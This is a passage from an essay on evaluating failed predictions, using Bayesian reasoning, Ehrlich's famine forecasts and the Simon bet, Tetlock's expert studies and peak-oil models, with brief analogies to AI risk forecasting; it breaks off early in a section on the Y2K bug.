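When no separate test is available, we can still use Bayes' rule to divide the blame between the core claim and an auxiliary assumption. Suppose someone gives the core a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and considers them independent, meaning that learning about one would not change their view of the other. They then observe something that is impossible if both are true, but has a probability of 0.5 if only one is true or if neither is.

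| Core | Auxiliary | Before | Probability of the observation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of all the products, 0.23. The core falls from 0.9 to 0.78, while the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.13. A person who starts with 0.5 for the core and 0.9 for the auxiliary should instead lower the core to 0.09 and the auxiliary only to 0.82. In both cases, the assumption that started out less probable falls further. Two people can therefore watch the same prediction fail, reason correctly, and disagree more than they did before. Their dispute is over their starting probabilities and the reasons for them.

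This also offers a partial substitute for the time limit that Lakatos left out. Suppose the first person replaces the failed auxiliary with a new one, again with probability 0.6, and the new prediction also fails. The probability of the core drops to 0.59, and a third such failure lowers it to 0.37. No single failure refutes the core, but each failed repair makes it less probable. The person could slow the decline by trusting each new auxiliary less, but the theory would then make weaker predictions.

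The philosopher Jon Dorling introduced this kind of analysis in 1979 with a case about the Moon, which he restates in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The Moon appeared to be very slowly speeding up, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory. Then Adams, who had also worked on Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was noticeably changing the speed of the Earth's rotation.

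Dorling also starts with 0.9 for the core and 0.6 for the auxiliary, but his core falls only to 0.897, while his auxiliary drops to 0.003. The results differ because he estimates that only about 2 percent of the rivals to Newton, weighted by how probable astronomers thought them, would have produced the Moon's motion without help from another cause. Rejecting Newton would therefore have explained very little. Even with the starting values swapped, the core falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. So the rule that the weaker assumption loses more probability holds in the simple example, where all the surviving combinations explain the observation equally well, but it can fail when they don't.

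Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, as nearly every rival theory had predicted, so the result counted heavily against Marx's theory. An uneventful AI milestone resembles the Marx case more than the Moon case, since people who think AI is safe expected nothing to happen. Someone who warns of catastrophe can't say, as the astronomers could, that the rival view predicted the result just as badly. With starting probabilities of 0.9 for the core claim and 0.6 for the auxiliary, confidence in the core should fall to 0.78 if a true core and a false auxiliary made an uneventful milestone certain. It should fall to 0.64 if they made one only 50% likely. Sceptics should likewise lower their confidence when they predict that AI will not reach some capability and it does.

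The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a general formula in 2001 that gives exactly the 0.78 and 0.13 in the table. It assumes that the observation matters only because it rules out the core and the auxiliary both being true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that this assumption simplifies much more than it appears to. Dorling's Moon example supports their objection. The observation there also counted against most of Newton's rivals, and a formula that ignores this would have lowered confidence in Newton far too much.

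Mayo objects to the whole approach. As Hartmann (2024) notes, she called it "Dorling's Homework Problem", in which a student knows how scientists divided the blame and must find starting probabilities that reproduce that result. This method can make almost any verdict look rational. Her criticism is strongest when people choose the probabilities after the event. If they write them down beforehand, the calculation determines how much confidence they should lose, and others can check whether they accept that loss.

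### Four questions to ask about a repair

1. **Was it stated before the failure?** An exception that someone wrote down in advance can't be an excuse invented afterwards. But Le Verrier proposed Neptune only after Uranus had gone astray, so a late repair can still be correct. It just needs better answers to the other questions.
2. **Does it have independent support?** Triton's orbit confirmed that Neptune had enough mass to disturb Uranus. Vulcan had only scattered sightings that other astronomers could not repeat.
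3. **Does it rule out anything new?** Le Verrier's prediction for Neptune would have failed if Galle had found only known stars in that part of the sky. A swarm of invisible bodies near the Sun is compatible with almost any search that finds nothing.
4. **What did it cost the theory?** In the worked example, the first repair lowers the core from 0.9 to 0.78, and three lower it to 0.37. Someone who makes three repairs and is still at 0.9 needs to show that the rival theories did just as badly.

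## The Population Bomb and the bet over metal prices

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. The Ehrlichs predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" despite any emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The forecast failed, but Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, defended it for more than forty years. People who doubt warnings about AI often cite the book as a precedent.

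Ehrlich soon raised his predicted death toll. In 1970 he predicted that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death within the decade, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't*. In a 1974 book quoted in Leo Magazine's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, he warned that a billion or more people could starve and that many key minerals would be nearly depleted before 1985.

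Ehrlich's core claim was that humanity was outgrowing the Earth's capacity to support it and that this would end in mass death. To predict this for the 1970s, he also had to assume that farmers could not raise their harvests much and that birth rates would not fall soon.

### What happened to food and population

The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970, and at fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. These figures are rough, since they cover only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, and Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) warns that reliable data become harder to collect as an emergency worsens. But the count is very unlikely to have missed hundreds of millions of deaths. The decline may not last, since the foundation finds that famines in the latest five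 years killed as many people as those of 1990 to 2000.

Ehrlich preferred a broader measure that includes chronic hunger. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, according to an encyclopedia entry on *The Population Bomb*. Spread evenly over those forty years, that is 5 to 7.5 million deaths a year, or at most 75 million in the 1970s, far fewer than he had forecast for that decade. Many of those deaths would have occurred even if hunger had stayed at its 1968 level, whereas Ehrlich had predicted that it would get much worse.

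The death rate fell instead of rising. Fourie, in *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?*, gives 13.52 deaths per 1,000 people in 1968 and 8.76 in 2021, even though 2021 was a pandemic year. Meanwhile, the population more than doubled, and the calories available per person rose by 24 percent.

The assumption about harvests failed first. Ehrlich wrote that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and in 1967 he had called for an end to emergency food aid there because he thought the situation was hopeless. By then plant breeders had already developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain when farmers gave it enough fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. In the following decades the country's population doubled, and its people ate more on average. The Breakthrough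 Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* credits government policy and markets as well as technology.

Birth rates also fell much faster than Ehrlich expected. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have slightly more than two today. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich later attributed the decline to women's education, new jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of large families. He had recommended compulsion if voluntary birth control didn't work, but most of these changes did not require it.

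An older forecast shows how badly a population trend can mislead. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, describes a calculation by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They found that past population figures roughly fitted a formula, 179 billion divided by the number of years until late 2026. The formula gives 2.7 billion people for 1960, not far from the true 3 billion, but about 26 billion for 2020, when the real figure was under 8 billion. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The population stopped following the curve because growth slowed from the late 1960s, just as Ehrlich's book was becoming famous.

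Some evidence also counts against Ehrlich's core claim, which he could otherwise keep by blaming the auxiliary assumptions for all this. Our World in Data's *Does population growth lead to hunger and famine?* (2018) points out that many countries with fast-growing populations have substantially reduced hunger. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) explains that famines have increasingly had political causes, particularly war. Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries on Earth, had a famine in 1974, in the decade Ehrlich had named, but the amount of food available per person had not fallen significantly. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay.

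### A thousand dollars of metal

The economist Julian Simon believed that scarcity prompts people to find new supplies, use less and invent substitutes, so raw materials get cheaper in the long run. In 1971 Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more realistically, to bet $10,000 that raw material prices would not rise. Ehrlich could choose any material and any date more than a year away.

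Ehrlich accepted the challenge with two other scientists, John Harte and John Holdren. They picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would work out the inflation-adjusted cost of the same quantities. Simon would pay the difference if the total was above $1,000, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the total was below. Simon had reduced the stake himself, and Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* calculates that this saved his opponents more than $5,000.

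The world's population grew by more than 800 million over those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Chromium fell from $3.90 a pound to $3.70 and tin from $8.72 to $3.88, real drops of about 40 percent and more than 70 percent. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had taken the bigger risk. *Better lucky than good*, a reanalysis of the bet by financial economists, treats his side as a short sale, in which an investor sells something in the hope of buying it back for less. Simon could win at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless, while his possible losses had no limit.

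### How much one bet can show

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent across all of them. He would also have won 59.5 percent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he and Simon actually bet on was one of the fifteen worst for him. Kiel and her colleagues conclude that in any gamble it is better to be lucky than good, and that nobody should use Simon's win as an argument against environmental regulation.

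Their result doesn't show that Ehrlich was right, because the 99 ten-year periods overlap. Each shares nine of its ten years with the next, so the data contain only about ten independent decades. McClintick and Emmett (2005) looked at the ten decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. The average gain also depends heavily on where the data end. A working-paper version by Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) used prices only up to 2007 and found an average of 10.5 percent. Including 2008 added only one ten-year period, 1998 to 2008, but it was the most profitable of all for Ehrlich.

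The result also depends on how prices are measured. If the two men had measured them in hours of work, Simon would have won more often, because American wages rose faster than consumer prices over the century.

A single bet can still provide some evidence. Suppose someone thinks that metal prices have a 70 percent chance of rising over ten years if Ehrlich is right about scarcity, and a 40 percent chance if Simon is. A fall in prices is then half as likely if Ehrlich is right (30 percent) as it is if Simon is (60 percent). If they started with even odds, a fall should lower their probability for Ehrlich's view to one in three. That is a substantial drop, but a price rise in the following decade would undo most of it.

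Metal prices are also a poor proxy for whether population growth leads to catastrophe. A shortage of a metal such as tungsten does not cause starvation, and Kiel and her colleagues note that recessions, political upheaval, speculation and cartels also affect prices. The price of tin, for example, crashed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money to support it. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of everything is left.

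Ehrlich later wrote that he had considered renewable resources more important than metals but went along with the bet. That is a reasonable point about his core claim, but it does not defend his 1974 prediction that key minerals would be running out by 1985. The bet tested that prediction quite well, using metals and a date he had chosen himself.

Simon could be just as selective about tests. He offered a second bet for up to $20,000, and Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied with fifteen trends they expected to get worse over ten years, including global temperature, cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, comparing their offer to a bet on the state of the running track when his prediction was about the athletes. He had a point, because a country with less cropland per person may simply have better yields. But the price of tin is also an indirect measure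 of human welfare. Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak calculated in 2021 that Simon would have lost on eleven of the fifteen trends. He lost a separate bet on timber prices that he made with a forestry professor in 1996.

### Ehrlich's defences

Ehrlich admitted in 2004 that some of what he predicted had not happened, but said he felt "little embarrassment". In their 2009 retrospective, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, he and Anne Ehrlich complained that critics had mistaken the book's scenarios for predictions. They were right about the scenarios, which they had presented as stories to help readers think about the future, but the opening lines about hundreds of millions of deaths were not part of any scenario.

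Four other defences need a closer look. The questions are the same as for Neptune and Vulcan: whether anyone stated the repair beforehand, whether it has independent support, whether it rules anything out, and what the theory had to give up for it.

The best defence of Ehrlich's forecast is that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice from the mid-1960s, only bought time. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, spoke of a "breathing space" when he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, and thought the new crops could provide enough food for about three decades. Ehrlich can't claim the same foresight, since he had written that no crash programme would prevent the famines.

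Plenty of independent evidence shows that yields rose, but less shows that the new crops prevented a catastrophe. The political scientist Roger Pielke argues that the famine they supposedly averted is a myth. If he is right, the crops may have fed people better without postponing any disaster. Treating Borlaug's three decades as a deadline makes the defence testable. The deadline passed in 2000, the population has since grown by about 2 billion, and famines still kill far fewer people than they did in the 1960s. The defence should also have lowered Ehrlich's confidence, because it implies that food production can respond quickly to need.

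Another defence is that only the date was wrong. The New York Times obituary called Ehrlich's predictions "premature", a description the Washington Examiner criticised. The date was already looser in the wording that Leo Magazine quotes, which put the deaths in "the 1970s and 1980s". A prediction with a later deadline can still be tested, but calling it "premature" without giving a new date leaves nothing to test.

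Ehrlich also did not seem to think the delay weakened the theory. In 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he were writing the book again. He and Anne Ehrlich had also argued in *The Population Explosion* (1990) that the catastrophe had already arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was merely late.

Defenders also say that the warning helped to prevent the harm. The timing counts against this for food, because India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. The claim is more plausible for birth rates, since public alarm about population probably increased support for family planning. But the Ehrlichs had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate, so anyone who credits the warning with preventing that rise has to accept that this part of the forecast was wrong.

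The warning also had harmful effects. The geographer Danny Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a visionary. She points out that he wanted to press India to sterilise men with several children, and to have the United States send helicopters and surgical instruments. In 1976 Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many under duress. Ehrlich was one of many people urging population control on India at the time, so he isn't solely responsible. For the same reason, he can't take much credit for the fall in birth rates.

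The Ehrlichs made the boldest defence of the book in 2009, when they argued that it was too optimistic because it had underestimated environmental dangers such as climate change. Independent evidence for climate change is very strong, and the Ehrlichs deserve some credit for predicting environmental decline, given the eleven trends that Simon would have lost on. But this evidence supports a different theory, in which heat and damaged ecosystems cause the harm rather than farmers failing to keep up with demand.

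The journalist Dan Gardner accuses Ehrlich of a double standard for claiming credit for one of his scenarios, global warming, while disowning the ones that failed. The defence also breaks the rule that Yudkowsky illustrated with the witch trials, since the absence of mass starvation in the 1970s should have lowered Ehrlich's confidence. New evidence about the climate could still have made him more worried overall, as long as he also counted the absence of famines against his view.

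### How experts explain their mistakes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard similar defences from specialists in politics and economics. Collins describes the study, which ran for almost 20 years, in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock asked experts to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each of three possible outcomes of an event was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The 284 experts gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates.

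For some events, Tetlock also asked the experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He used the ratio of these likelihoods in Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should change their view once the outcome was known. Experts whose forecasts had failed generally changed their views less than they should have. The shortfall was larger among those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea, than among foxes, who drew on many ideas.

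Tetlock catalogued the reasons they gave. Some said they were "off on timing" and that the event would still happen. Others said they were almost right, because it had nearly happened. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) describes both as classic defences and adds that vague forecasts are even easier to protect, because "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 percent. Ehrlich deserves some credit for being more specific and naming a decade and a number.

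Ehrlich was less careful once the dates had passed. He used the timing defence when he called the famines premature. He also conceded that he would have lost his bet that England would not exist in 2000, but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems", which is a version of the "almost right" defence.

A third group of experts said they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it. If underestimating does more harm, that can justify a warning even when the danger is improbable, but it is no reason to keep the same probability after the prediction fails. False alarms can also do great harm, as when India sterilised people by force.

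Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, but they are suspicious because the experts who had been wrong used them far more than those who had been right. Someone who claims to have been almost right after a failed prediction should be equally ready to admit that a successful one almost failed.

People on the other side of environmental disputes do the same. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a $100 bet about global temperatures between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic named Ellsaesser. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 became the hottest year on record. "I think he lucked out," Ellsaesser said, adding that the result didn't change his opinion. One hot year was weak evidence, but he had thought it good enough to bet on.

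In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group that expected a great flood in 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the members believed more strongly than before and began to seek converts. Kelly (2025) disputes this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using archival evidence. He finds that the group's leader, Dorothy Martin, took back her prophecy, that the group broke up and that it stopped trying to win converts. Tetlock's results are a better guide to what usually happens after a forecast fails. Most experts changed their minds a little, but not enough.

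## Peak oil and the moving date of the peak

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins a lasting decline. Geologists have forecast its date since 1956, and several of those dates have passed while production kept growing. Ehrlich's defenders could call his famine predictions premature without explaining how late the famines should be, but the oil forecasters had a mathematical model. Anyone can use it to calculate how far a new estimate of the world's oil should move the date, and compare that with how far the forecasters moved it.

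### Hubbert's method

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the method to American oil producers in March 1956. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) starts from two facts. Production of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced. If a geologist can estimate that total, the area under the future part of the curve must equal the estimate minus what has already been produced.

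Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce a total of 150 billion barrels, and it had already produced about 53 billion by the end of 1955. Production was still growing, and the remaining oil also had to cover a long decline, so he could hardly place the peak later than about 1965. When he tested an estimate 50 billion barrels higher, a difference equal to eight fields the size of the giant one in East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

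US oil production did peak in 1970, which made Hubbert famous. *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) says he forecast a peak around 1970, but that date came from the larger of his two totals for recoverable oil. His own estimate of the total put the peak in 1965, five years too early.

His forecast for the world was less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum production rate two and a half times that of 1956, which put the peak at about 2000. The world had used just over 800 billion barrels by the end of 1997, so it must have passed the halfway mark of 625 billion around 1990, but production was still rising.

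Hubbert drew his 1956 curves to fit the area. The usual mathematical version, which came later, assumes that cumulative production follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

Q = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Q is the oil produced up to year t, U is the total that people will ever recover, and k sets how fast production grows at first. Yearly production is the slope of this curve, kQ(1 − Q/U). While Q is small, production grows by nearly k a year, or about 5 percent if k is 0.05. As the oil runs down, the part in brackets shrinks and growth slows. Production is highest when Q is half of U, in year t0.

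The formula comes close to Hubbert's hand-drawn results. With 53 billion barrels used and US production of 2.42 billion in 1955, it gives a peak in 1964 for the smaller total and 1972 for the larger one.

### Why the date moves

Rearranging the formula gives the number of years until the peak:

years to peak = ln(U/Q − 1) / k

Suppose the world has used 900 billion barrels and k is 0.05. If the total is 1,800 billion, half the oil has gone and the peak is now. If the total is 2,700 billion, the peak is about 14 years away (ln(2)/0.05).

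Past production doesn't settle which total is right, because nobody can measure k separately. Forecasters adjust it together with the total until the curve fits the record. If k is 0.05 in both cases, the smaller total implies that the world now produces 22.5 billion barrels a year and the larger one implies 30 billion, so the current figure would rule out at least one of them. But if k is 0.0375 for the larger total, both curves give 22.5 billion barrels today, and the peak for the larger total is 18 years away instead of 14.

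| | Total of 1,800 billion, k = 0.05 | Total of 2,700 billion, k = 0.0375 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years ago | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| 20 years ago | 17.7 | 15.6 |
| 10 years ago | 21.2 | 19.3 |
| Now | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 years from now | 17.7 | 25.3 |

The figures are in billions of barrels a year. Over the past forty years the two curves never differ by more than about 12 percent, and wars and price shocks change actual production by similar amounts. For example, world demand for oil fell more than 10 percent after the price shock of 1979. Both curves therefore fit the past fairly well, but twenty years from now one is more than 40 percent above the other.

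A forecaster who finds good evidence for the larger total and moves the peak by 18 years may be reasoning correctly. The mistake was in the original forecast, which gave a single date when the data allowed any date in the following 18 years.

### From 2000 to 2010, and then shale

Some forecasters acknowledged that their date for the peak depended on the total amount of recoverable oil they assumed. In 2000 the physicist Albert Bartlett put the world peak at 2004 if the total was 2,000 billion barrels and at 2019 if it was 3,000 billion.

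The best-known forecast is "The End of Cheap Oil", published in *Scientific American* in March 1998. In it, petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère estimated that about 1,000 billion barrels of conventional oil remained to be produced, in addition to the 800 billion already used, and concluded that production would begin to decline before 2010. Laherrère recalled in Resilience's *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"* (2008) that the article drew on four earlier studies totaling about 1,350 pages.

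According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price*, pessimists at the time expected a peak between 2000 and 2020, while optimists thought better technology would delay it until well after that. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments of industrial countries, expected a peak between 2010 and 2020. The Princeton geologist Kenneth Deffeyes predicted that it would fall on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005, and later corrected the date to 16 December.

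Then American companies learned to extract oil from shale cheaply by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. In 2018, US production passed its 1970 record of about 9.6 million barrels a day. It averaged 13.7 million in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. Nearly half of the 2025 output came from the Permian Basin, a shale region in Texas and New Mexico, according to *US Crude Oil Production Hits Record 13.6M bpd* (2026).

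No small adjustment to Hubbert's US curve can account for this. On the logistic version with his larger total, the US would have produced only about 1.2 million barrels a day in 2025.

Hubbert's own paper contained a warning of what might go wrong with his forecast. Oil production in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, when geologists could search only by examining surface rocks, and then declined for about 25 years. Oil companies began exploring there with the seismograph in 1937, and by 1940 production had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert explained the cause of this second peak and expected a third cycle in Illinois. He acknowledged that a production curve may have several peaks, but he drew the curve for the whole country with only one.

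People who dismissed the peak made errors too. In the late 1990s the Energy Information Administration forecast that the world would use about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020, or nearly 110 million a day. According to the IEA, demand was only about 100 million a day in 2024. That error is much smaller than predicting a decline, but it shows that simply extending the trend was not reliable either.

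### The restriction to conventional oil

Defenders of the peak forecasts reply that the forecasts applied only to conventional oil, roughly the kind that flows from ordinary wells. On this view, shale and tar sands are a different resource, and their success does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

The distinction between conventional and unconventional oil is older than the shale boom. In 1956, Hubbert listed oil shale and tar sands separately and left them out of his curves for crude oil. He counted about 1,000 billion barrels in US oil shale alone. Campbell and Laherrère put the word "conventional" in the first line under their headline. They also estimated that the world would produce 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over the following sixty years, so it would be unfair to accuse them of inventing the category after their forecast failed.

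But that defense explains too little of the forecast's failure. Oil shale is easily confused with the rock that companies drill in the Permian Basin, but it contains a solid material that has to be heated to yield oil. The Permian wells produce liquid crude from rock too dense for the oil to flow out unaided. The US government counts that output as crude oil, which is what Hubbert was forecasting.

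Hubbert thought better extraction methods were unlikely to affect the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years and would mainly slow the decline afterwards. Instead, production later reached a second peak well above the first. A defender could point out that his totals covered only oil "producible by methods now in use", but if the forecast excludes every barrel that a new technique makes available, no quantity of oil could count against it.

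Campbell and Laherrère's main chart also can't be defended as a forecast for conventional oil alone, because it showed conventional and unconventional oil together starting a lasting decline within ten years. They argued that the industry would struggle to find the time and money to expand unconventional production quickly enough.

It is harder to establish whether conventional production did level off. The best evidence is the 2018 energy study by BGR, Germany's federal geological agency, quoted in WordDisk's *Jean Laherrere*, which found that conventional crude production had stagnated since 2005 and still made up around 79 percent of the total. That fits the 1998 forecast quite well, since growth stopped within the decade the two geologists had named. However, they had predicted a decline, and production following a logistic curve that peaked in 2005 with k at 0.05 would have fallen by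 about 10 percent by 2018.

The plateau also has more than one possible cause. Conventional fields may have been unable to produce more, as the geologists believed, or oil companies may have found it more profitable to drill for shale oil while some exporting countries held back production to support the price. A plateau is more likely if the geologists were right, but a plateau would not be surprising even if they were wrong.

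Laherrère's forecast for American natural gas was not even partly right. He expected production to fall to about 12 trillion cubic feet a year by 2020, according to WordDisk, but it had risen to 28.8 trillion by 2017.

### A peak without a collapse

A forecast of peak oil combines a claim about when oil production will stop growing with a claim about what will happen to people afterwards. The date can be wrong by decades without affecting the second claim, just as a late arrival of powerful AI would not affect most of Carlsmith's premises.

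Hubbert was calm about the consequences. He wrote that a peak did not mean the industrial world would soon run out of liquid fuels, because people could make them from other fossil fuels, and he had high hopes for nuclear power. Campbell was more alarmed, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Oil May Soon Run Low* he called the implications of the coming crisis staggering, since billions of people relied on farm machinery for their food. The *Scientific American* article said that with enough preparation the transition need not be traumatic. Other writers on peak oil predicted the collapse of industrial economies.

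To predict a collapse from a peak in oil production, a forecaster has to make at least two assumptions that don't follow from the shape of Hubbert's curve. One is that other fuels can't replace the missing oil in time at a price people can afford. The other is that people can't greatly reduce how much oil they use.

The defence based on conventional oil makes this problem worse. If conventional production stopped growing in 2005, the event that was supposed to cause the trouble has already happened. Oil prices rose steeply up to 2008, as they should in a shortage, but those prices also made shale drilling worth the investment. Suppose someone had thought that a peak in conventional oil had a 50 percent chance of leading to economic collapse, and that any collapse had an 80 percent chance of coming by 2018. After thirteen years without a collapse, they should lower their estimate from 50 to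 about 17 percent. A defender who uses the plateau to claim that the geology was right has to accept this lower estimate as well. Someone who says that the peak hasn't happened yet avoids it, but has to admit that the date was wrong.

The 2026 war with Iran cut oil supply by more than the logistic curve with k at 0.05 does over the first ten years after a peak. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that disruption around the Strait of Hormuz had cut supply from the Gulf by 2.8 billion barrels by November, which is about 7 percent of what the world uses in a year. The EIA expects Brent crude, the international benchmark, to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. Yet it still forecasts that the US economy will grow by 2.1 percent, the same as the year before.

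This is only modest evidence against a collapse. The United States produces much of its own oil, and countries could draw on their stocks because they expected supplies to return. In a permanent decline, they could not expect that, though people would have longer to adapt.

The official outlooks now focus on demand. Under the IEA's stated policies scenario, which includes measures that governments have firmly planned, demand peaks around 2030 (Lichtenberg, *IEA heralds 'the Age of Electricity'*, 2025). The IEA's 2026 outlook puts demand at just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035, or 97 million if countries respond to the war by switching to electricity faster. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, forecasts no peak. It expects demand to rise from 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025 to 113.3 million in 2030 (MarineLink, *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next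 Four Years*, 2026) and 124.1 million in 2050 (Novruz, *OPEC*, 2026). Its members have an interest in high forecasts because oil provides much of their governments' income.

If the IEA is right, oil production will peak because people buy electric cars and need less oil. That would not mean Hubbert's warning was right but thirty years early, although the production graph could look the same. Hubbert's peak comes from a limited supply, so it should bring scarcity and high prices, whereas falling demand should make the remaining oil cheaper.

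### When a moved date is principled

Tetlock's experts often said they were "off on timing" when their forecasts failed, and people who revise their AI timelines can expect others to suspect them of making the same excuse. The oil forecasts suggest four ways to tell an honest revision from an excuse.

The forecaster should have published the model, so that others can calculate the new date. Hubbert did this in 1956, and even gave the size of the squares on his graph paper. Campbell and Laherrère explained their method and printed their totals, but their estimates relied on a consulting firm's database of some 18,000 oil fields, so readers could check the arithmetic much more easily than the data. Campbell writes in *Looking back 10 years* that the article came out of a study they had made for that firm, Petroconsultants.

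A revision should also name the quantity that changed, and the change should be large enough to explain the new date. Campbell's revision meets this standard well. The Petroconsultants study of 1995 gave a total of 1,800 billion barrels and a peak in 2005. By 1999 he was using a total of 2,000 billion and a peak around 2010. With 800 billion barrels used and production of 23.6 billion a year, the increase should delay the peak by about four years under the formula, and he moved it by five. A delay of twenty years, or any delay with the total unchanged, would have needed another explanation.

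New evidence must be able to move the date earlier as well as later. Hubbert said in 1956 that a higher maximum production rate would bring the peak sooner and a lower one would delay it. In 1977 he moved the world peak from 2000 to 1995, even though his estimate of the total had risen to 2,000 billion barrels, because the world was using oil much faster than he had assumed. If a forecaster's date only ever moves later, readers can predict the next delay. So can the forecaster, who by the rule Yudkowsky illustrated with the witch trials should already have included it in the estimate.

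Finally, a forecaster should widen their range if the peak falls outside it. A miss is evidence about the model as well as about oil, because it shows that the forecaster was too sure of at least one number. Deffeyes moved his predicted peak by three weeks, although plausible estimates of total recoverable oil differed by enough to move it by more than a decade. The range can narrow again once production has been falling for years, because the data then constrain the total much better than they can before the peak.

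The IEA's recent outlooks come fairly close to meeting all four conditions. In 2024 every one of its scenarios had oil demand peaking before 2030. A year later it brought back a scenario in which demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050 with no peak, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) describes. The IEA attributed that result to the assumption that governments add no new policies to those already in place. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, notes that the main scenarios changed little in 2026 despite the war. But the agency added a scenario with a faster switch to electricity, in which demand falls to 85 million barrels a day by 2050. The IEA has avoided false precision partly by giving these scenarios no probabilities, which means it doesn't say which future it expects.

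## The Y2K bug and whether a disaster was prevented

When oil production kept growing, forecasters could move the date of the peak, but warnings about the Y2K ("year 2000") bug had a fixed date, 1 January 2000. The bug was a fault in the way computers stored years, and many people feared it would cut off electricity, water and banking all at once that day. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the day came. Many of those who had worked on the repairs believed they had prevented a disaster, while sceptics believed none had been coming.

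### How two missing digits could cause a failure

In the 1960s, programmers often kept data on punched cards with room for only 80 characters, so they wrote 1968 as 68. The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work in the 1990s, gives two reasons in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) why programmers kept using two-digit years after they stopped using the cards. New programs had to exchange data with old ones, and few programmers expected their work to last until 2000.

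Storing a year as two digits worked while every date fell in the same century. When the year went from 99 to 00, programs that sorted records, checked expiry dates or counted the days between two events could get the wrong answer. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

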